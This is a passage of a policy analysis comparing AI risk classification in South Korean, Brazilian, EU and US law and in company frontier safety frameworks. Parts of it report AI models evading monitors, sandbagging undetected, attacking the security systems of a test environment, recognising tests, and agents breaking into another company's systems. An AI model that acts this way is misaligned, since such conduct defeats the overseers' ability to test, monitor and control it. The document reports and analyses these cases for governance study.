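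The ministry may have accepted such estimates but thought the models failed another condition. Newer models had overtaken Grok 3 by January, so the ministry could have argued that Grok 3 no longer used cutting-edge technology. That argument would not work for the best models of the day, and it is hard to see how those could lack the potential for widespread effects. Alternatively, the ministry may not have accepted the estimates. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it from things like the number of chips and the length of training. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model met the 10^26 standard itself, although the government expected such models to appear. This suggests that the second explanation is more likely.

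The government does not seem to have revised this statement either, though each new generation of models has made it harder to defend. As long as the statement stands, no model falls into South Korea's class for the strongest models.

### The disputes of 2026

By late September 2026, companies had sent 461 online queries to the ministry's help desk for the Act. Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported that 117 of them, about a quarter, were about whether something was high-impact AI. Only questions about transparency, such as how to label AI-generated content, were more common. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect, and that the criteria belong in a statute or a binding decree.

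Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026) reported in September that the government had instead begun to revise the guidelines to make the high-impact criteria more specific. More examples would help companies, but a court could still disagree with them, so Seon's objection would remain.

A more basic dispute is about who the law applies to. At a seminar on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, asked what happens when a financial company screens loan applications with AI it built itself. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026) reports the argument, which depends on the word "provides".

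The Act covers two kinds of business. According to Shin & Kim's summary, an AI developer develops and provides AI, and the other kind of business provides products or services using AI that a developer has provided. Suppose the bank from the earlier example writes its own software for assessing loans. The software never leaves the bank, so the bank could argue that it does not provide AI and is not a developer. It did not get the software from another developer, so it could argue that it is not in the second group either. On that reading, the bank would have no duty to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang worries that people who do not know AI was used cannot challenge the result or ask for a remedy.

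Kang said only that lawmakers should rule out this reading, not that the law exempts such a bank. There are already good reasons to reject that reading. Loan assessment is one of just two examples in the Act's entry on decisions about individuals, and lawmakers can hardly have meant it to cover only lenders that buy their software. Shin & Kim give the example of a company that develops generative AI and provides loan screening, and place it in both groups. According to Eichen, the duty to give notice appears to apply whenever a company uses a high-impact system to provide a service, even if the customer never deals with the AI directly.

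But the bank could argue that it is exempt from the notice and labelling duties, because Shin & Kim list an exception for AI that a company uses solely for its internal business. An applicant refused a loan would probably not consider the assessment internal. Loan assessment is on the list, so any gap would not result from sorting AI by use. Legislators could close it by extending the definition to businesses that use their own AI to make decisions about other people.

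Kang also found the limits of the list unclear. The Act doesn't mention automatically setting insurance premiums, automatically trading shares, or making decisions about staff after they have been hired, though all three can affect people a great deal. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but aren't high-impact.

Members of the National Assembly have proposed amendments to settle some of this. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten others, would add AI that significantly influences job placement, the allocation of work and personnel management. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven others, would make businesses limit in advance what an AI agent is permitted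 to do.

The bill of 3 August would go further, because it concerns models rather than uses. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other members want the state to be able to designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argue that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models or the cyber threats they create. Their argument does not account for Article 32, but their complaint is understandable because the government says that Article 32 covers no existing model.

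If the state could designate individual models, it could regulate a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. How useful this power was would depend on what evidence the state needed and whether it could see test results before release. Without clear criteria, companies would find it even harder to predict their duties than they do with "significant effect".

The bill also has to fit the government's wider plans for AI legislation. On 6 November, Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026) reported that the government will rely first on the Basic Act and other existing laws, and propose separate laws for fields with gaps, such as defence and security. An amendment to the Basic Act would fit the first part of that plan. But Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) mentions that the Act exempts national security systems, so a rule on models that endanger national security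 might end up in a separate law.

### Brazil's two tiers

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is closer to the EU Act. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate approved an amended text on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, set up a special committee on the bill in 2025. The Chamber may still change the text, and the Senate would then have to consider the changes.

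The top tier in that version is excessive risk, and the bill would prohibit developing, implementing or using systems in it. Most of these systems are defined by their purpose, such as inducing people to harm their own health or safety, or predicting from someone's personality or past behaviour that they will commit a crime. Public authorities could not use universal scores for social behaviour to decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets access to goods and services. The bill would also ban real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

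This tier also includes autonomous weapons systems, which the EU Act does not ban. Brazil's ban may be narrower than it appears because the bill exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence.

The second tier, high risk, includes recruitment, admission to schools and universities, eligibility for essential services, the administration of justice, border control, medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles. Many entries carry their own conditions. For example, AI that serves as a safety device in a water or electricity network is high-risk only if it could seriously endanger people and interrupt essential services, and only if it plays a determining part in the outcome. The bill also excludes from this tier systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the result. Like the exceptions in Article 6(3) of the EU Act, this would keep tools that only sort files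 from counting as high-risk.

Under Brazil's bill, companies would do most of the classifying. Before putting a system on the market, they could carry out a preliminary risk assessment, which the bill treats as good practice but makes compulsory for general-purpose and generative AI.

A national system of regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority, would issue detailed rules on the high-risk list and could identify new high-risk uses. The regulators would have to consider how likely and severe the harm is, and base their decision on at least one of several criteria, such as discrimination, effects on vulnerable groups and whether the harm is reversible. Unlike the European Commission, they could add uses in any area without a new law.

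The bill also has a class for general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk, but it defines this risk by harmful effects on fundamental rights and sets no compute threshold. Developers of these systems would have to test for foreseeable risks before release, record the risks they could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data. In the compulsory assessment, they would consider the uses they can reasonably expect. Helping with a pathogen might count, since developers already test for it, but a developer could argue that almost none of its customers would ever ask for such help. Because the bill does not name dangerous abilities to test for, much would depend on the regulators.

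### How the tests differ from a plain list

The EU Act makes exceptions to its list of purposes, so systems with a listed use do not all fall in the same tier. South Korea and Brazil move further away from classifying systems by listed use alone.

| | EU Act | South Korea | Brazil (Senate text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system high-risk or high-impact | A listed intended purpose, or a safety role in a regulated product | Use in a listed field, plus a potentially significant effect | A listed purpose and context, often with conditions on danger or influence |
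| Effect of human review | Does not by itself change the class | Can take a system out of the class | Matters where the AI must be a determining factor |
| Who can extend the list | The Commission, within eight areas | The government, by presidential decree | The regulators, using criteria in the bill |
| Test for the strongest models | Capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and two further conditions | Systemic risk, with no compute figure |

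The extra conditions reduce over-inclusion. A water company in Seoul that uses AI to draft its annual report has no reason to prepare a risk-management plan for it, and neither would one in São Paulo. But like the EU's exceptions, the conditions cannot cover a dangerous use that the list omits. Both countries rely on their power to extend the list to cover such uses, but that power does little against someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a weapon and has strong reason to hide the request.

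## Categories of dangerous capability

A capability category covers a request for help with a weapon, because a developer whose model could give real help has to guard against such requests however it markets the product.

AI companies wrote most of the categories, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework describes how the company looks for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published one after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to the 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues). The EU and California now require such documents from developers of the most capable models, so a company's wording can have legal consequences.

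### From a harm to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) derives categories of dangerous capability from severe harms, which it defines as those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For each harm, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of who could cause it and by what route. If a more capable model would be decisive on that route, OpenAI sets a capability threshold. It tests its models against the threshold and specifies the safeguards required for any model that crosses it.

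OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, as defined above.
- The harm would be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy once it had begun.

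Nuclear weapons are not on OpenAI's main list partly because a capability must be measurable to be included. In April 2025 the company moved them to a list of areas for further research, because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. A list made this way partly reflects what companies know how to test. The last criterion also tends to exclude harm that builds up slowly.

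### Biological weapons as an example

The harm in this category is thousands of deaths from an attack with a disease agent. An attacker has to get through several stages, and OpenAI's tests cover five of them, from the first idea to releasing the agent. Failure at any stage could end the attempt.

Much of the science relevant to biological and chemical threats is public, but laboratory work often goes wrong, and a beginner may not be able to tell why. An experienced scientist could help, though few would agree to. A model that could take the scientist's place would remove an obstacle for many people, so OpenAI sets its lower threshold, called High, at models that give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with only basic technical training, enabling them to create a known biological or chemical threat.

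"Counterfactual" refers to what the person could have done without the model, so the threshold is defined by uplift. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date helps reveal gradual increases. Suppose a novice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success in 2021, and five successive models each doubled it. The fifth would raise it to 32 in 10,000, but a company that compared each model only with the last would find just a doubling each time and could miss most of that increase.

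OpenAI does not put a number on "meaningful", so people could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 should count.

A model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

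OpenAI tests what a determined attacker could get from a model, so it uses versions that rarely refuse, at their strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. It begins with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask experts to probe the model or commission laboratory studies. Trials that compare people working with and without a model measure uplift more directly, but they are slow. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

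A model at the High level needs security controls against theft and, before release, safeguards against misuse. The safeguards can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do, and limiting access to people the company trusts. The model's class depends only on its capability, so the safeguards do not change it.

### How the three companies' frameworks differ

OpenAI has two more categories besides biological and chemical weapons.

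| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
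| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Does research at a superhuman level, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Outsiders would find it hard to check the thresholds for self-improvement, because they depend on how productive OpenAI's own staff are. The duties also differ between categories. High capability in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, as well as safeguards against misuse. For self-improvement, the only specific duty at the High level is to improve security.

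At the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them.

Anthropic's policy used to work similarly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still tied its thresholds to the ASL-3 safeguards, but allowed interim measures if the company could not implement them immediately.

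Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company describes what its models can do, how they could cause harm and what it is doing about it. The policy also separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. A dangerous capability is now one part of a broader judgement about risk, and less of the response is fixed in advance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle and argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on.

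Google DeepMind also sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four areas they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company also tracks instrumental reasoning, roughly a model's ability to work out that steps such as evading oversight would serve its goal. But its framework leaves much to the company's discretion, using phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

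As written, OpenAI's thresholds now determine more of the company's response to a dangerous capability than Anthropic's do. OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time in August 2026.

### Models that companies have put above a threshold

Companies have often acted before the evidence was conclusive. In 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, and then gpt-5-thinking, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said, in text reproduced by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm but was taking a precautionary approach. In May 2025 Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

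OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets new laws, states that a poor result on certain tests can help rule out a capability, but a good result does not prove that the model has it (OpenAI, 2026). A model that fails an exam on laboratory methods is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but one that passes may still be no help when an experiment goes wrong. Treating uncertain cases as if the model had crossed the threshold reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, but it also means that some models have safeguards they do not need, which can hinder legitimate biologists.

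In July 2026, OpenAI treated its three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A month later, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model, Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, gained full control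 of a well-defended operating system.

This is much stronger evidence than the companies had for their biological thresholds in 2025. Testers can let a model attack computers they own and see whether it succeeds, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Judgements about biology will probably keep depending on indirect measures.

In November, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first publicly released model at High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical biological thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the model should be rated Critical in biology but was not sure.

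Whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development is less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training, stricter isolation of test environments and much wider monitoring. The pause was partly a response to a separate incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. But it continued smaller-scale work on Astra and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

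OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still promising to do so, and it does not appear to have published a new version before the release. Outsiders had no standard written in advance for judging the safeguards OpenAI described in its announcements, though OpenAI could argue that those safeguards amounted to the missing standard.

### The four risks in the EU's Code of Practice

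The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign the part on systemic risk must write a safety framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes the Code as narrowing systemic risk to four kinds. OpenAI's governance framework defines them along these lines:

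- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to build or more destructive.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** people use a model to distort others' behaviour strategically, for example through influence operations or election interference.
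- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The list mixes capabilities with outcomes. Cyber offence is something a model can do or help with, so testers can give the model tasks and count its successes. Loss of control is an outcome that depends on what the model can do, what it tends to do and how well its developer can monitor and stop it.

OpenAI defines its tiers for loss of control by what a model can do. In the lowest tier, a model can finish complex tasks and, when strongly prompted, deceive people in narrow situations. In the middle tier, it works about as well as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In the highest tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can hide its behavior well enough that monitoring cannot reliably show whether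 it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks of self-improvement.

OpenAI has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation. It considers monitoring after release a better answer to many of these risks than testing beforehand, which is reasonable because persuading people to get vaccinated takes much the same skill as persuading them to stay at home on election day. The two differ in their purpose, their audience and the truth of the message, so harmful manipulation is closer to a category of use than the other entries are. OpenAI left persuasion out of its own framework in 2025 because the harm did not meet its definition of severe, but the Code reintroduced it.

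When a category is defined by an outcome, a company cannot ignore a new route to that outcome merely because its tests were designed for an old one. But it is harder to say when a particular model has reached the threshold.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do if someone tries hard to make it, while a propensity is what the model tends to do when it has the opportunity. A terrorist who asks for help with a weapon supplies the intention, so the main question is whether the model can help, and its tendency to refuse is one of the safeguards. When a model acts on its own, there may be no malicious user, and then its ability to break into a computer network causes harm only if the model tries to use it.

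Suppose two models each carry out a million tasks. The weaker one tries to break out of its restricted environment once in 1,000 tasks and succeeds in one attempt out of 100, which gives ten escapes. The stronger one succeeds in half its attempts but tries only once in a million tasks, so the expected number of escapes is 0.5. If the stronger model tried as often as the weaker one, it would escape 500 times, but a test of capability alone cannot distinguish a strong model that rarely tries from one that tries often.

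OpenAI gave its models GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very difficult hacking tasks, along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never did, although it was the better hacker and belonged to the higher capability class. OpenAI still required protections against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by Astra itself, because even a rare lapse could do great damage.

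Propensity is also harder to establish than capability. One successful attack proves that a model can carry out that attack, but good behaviour in thousands of tests does not prove that the model will behave well in real use. The tests are even weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. Mowshowitz, drawing on the system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

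A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. OpenAI defines sandbagging as an "ability and propensity", since the model needs both the skill to hide what it can do and a tendency to hide it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This makes a low score harder to trust, though it does not show that the model sandbags of its own accord.

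Autonomy also depends on what people permit a model to do. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. The same model could be at level 0 in a customer-service chatbot and at level 3 in a product that lets it act for long periods with delegated authority. Part of the danger comes from the system built around the model, so a test of the model alone will miss it.

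### Who sets the thresholds, and who checks them

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and others. That proposal draws on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave each company between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with lower marks for phrases like "may consider" than for firm promises. Four groups of criteria counted equally towards the total.

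| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere came last with 8 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and at most 10 per cent on looking for unidentified kinds of risk. Much higher scores seem feasible, since a company could reach 54 per cent just by copying its competitors' strongest commitments (bottom row of the table).

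The scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. Meta scored 21 per cent, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of practices, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. A document that set a threshold far too high could still score well, because the study checked whether commitments were present, not whether they were well designed. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, before the rewrite. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can predict from these documents than of how safe each company is.

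AI companies that write capability thresholds also decide whether their own models have crossed them. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

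A company can also remove a threshold. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version in August 2025 omitted them. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

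Toh and Jain accept that letting developers classify their own models is fast, but object that nobody else verifies the classifications. They want an independent body to certify them. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) also want test results that others can review, and thresholds set before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

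The companies reply, in part, that the science is too immature for rigid rules. OpenAI wants to weigh all the evidence because no single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can also cite Astra, where applying its own threshold delayed a major release. The delay is good evidence that a self-imposed threshold can disadvantage a company, though OpenAI also decided how long the delay would last.

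The companies have also begun to allow more outside review. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic changed its policy in April to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

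Outside testing has found at least one fault. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that ran without the separate software that normally filters dangerous biological requests. This version rarely refused to help users evade screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all the safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of the protection.

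SecureBio could find that fault because OpenAI gave it unusual access, including to a version of the model with no biological safeguards. But OpenAI still sets its own thresholds. Testers with that kind of access can catch a company misapplying its threshold, but they can't lower a threshold that is too high.

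## Training compute and company size as stand-ins for capability

Capability tests like OpenAI's take time and need unusual access to a model, so they are a poor way to decide whom a law covers. Legislators mostly use a proxy that is easier to measure and tends to rise with capability, usually training compute. American legislators often combine it with the developer's revenue or spending.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover its model, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Developers have to plan their training compute in advance to secure the chips, but nobody can test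 a model before it exists. Outsiders can find compute hard to check, as the uncertainty over Grok 3 in South Korea showed, but they can at least estimate it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give another reason to avoid direct tests of capability. If a company's duties began only when it found a dangerous ability in its model, the company would have an incentive not to look. Such abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

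### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold shifts the burden of proof but does not define the class.

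A provider whose model crosses the line must notify the Commission without delay. As Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, explains, the provider may argue that the model's "specific characteristics" keep it from posing a systemic risk. A model below the line can still enter the class, because the Commission can designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII gives the criteria:

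- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images
- the model's abilities, including its autonomy and how well it takes on new tasks
- its reach in the EU market, with a mark at 10,000 registered business users
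- the number of registered end users

The criteria on reach and user numbers let the Commission consider a popular model whose failure would affect many companies at once, regardless of what the model can do. Carey complains that the Act does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other, and that the Commission can apply them only after a model is on the market. The complaint about timing is fair for user numbers but not for parameters or compute, which a provider knows before release.

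Carey counted about 25 models that had passed 10^25 FLOP in 2025. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act.

### Whether high capability is enough

Scholars disagree about whether high capability alone puts a model in the class. Article 51 reads as if it does, since a model need meet only one of the two conditions. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, acknowledge this reading but reject it. They rely on Article 3(65), which separately defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model. Without this further test, they argue, a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would count as a systemic risk even if it could do no serious harm.

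The rebuttal procedure gives their reading some support. If a provider can have a model excluded from the class by pointing to its "specific characteristics", then capability is not the only criterion. Maldonado describes the rebuttal more narrowly, as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

The difference matters for a highly capable model with good safeguards. On the broader reading, those safeguards could take the model out of the class, and the provider would then no longer be legally required to maintain them, which would defeat much of the purpose of the class. The narrower reading avoids this problem and matches OpenAI's framework, where safeguards don't change a model's class.

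The word "specific" in Article 3(65) is also ambiguous. It could exclude every kind of risk that smaller models already pose, which was Kutterer's worry, but then hardly anything would qualify. It could instead cover any risk from an ability that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if older models share it, so large-scale discrimination might count. Hacker and colleagues would welcome such a broad rule but think the Act and the Commission's guidelines point against it.

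They settle on comparing the risk from the newest models with the risk from older ones. Help with biological weapons would be a systemic risk if the newest models gave attackers significantly more uplift than older ones did. If old and new models were about equally dangerous, the risk would not count as systemic, however serious it was.

This makes a model's status depend on its competitors. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen can still do so after better models overtake it, but it no longer matches the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". The compute presumption slows the effect, since it still applies to an overtaken model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP until the provider rebuts it or the Commission raises the threshold.

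### California's SB 53

SB 53 uses a fixed compute threshold, and developers cannot rebut the classification. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

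Most of the duties fall on large developers, which must publish and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report on each new model with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A company with $400 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish any assessment of its dangers.

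The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
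- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It counts expert help with a weapon such as a nerve agent even when a person directs the model, but it counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without "meaningful human oversight". A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network may be supplying that oversight, so the attack might not count.

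This definition doesn't mention compute, but the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need another law. It also wanted to avoid burdening those companies for now.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, and excluded models whose training compute cost less than $100 million. Maldonado notes that the amendment replaced both provisions with California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment also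 replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses much the same definitions. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

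Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It keeps the 10^26 training-compute threshold but sorts developers by revenue and spending on AI. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that developers in the top tier would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether they adequately control catastrophic risk. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

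| | Compute line | Company size for heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, open to rebuttal | No size test | In force for models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
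| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; top tier above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Bill before the House |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let an under secretary of commerce raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The official would have to take account of more efficient algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Evidence of such improvements could support a lower compute threshold, but the official would have no power to set one.

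The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September. As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House does not appear to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

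### A worked example

A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for training a language model as

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it.

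For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

**6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP**

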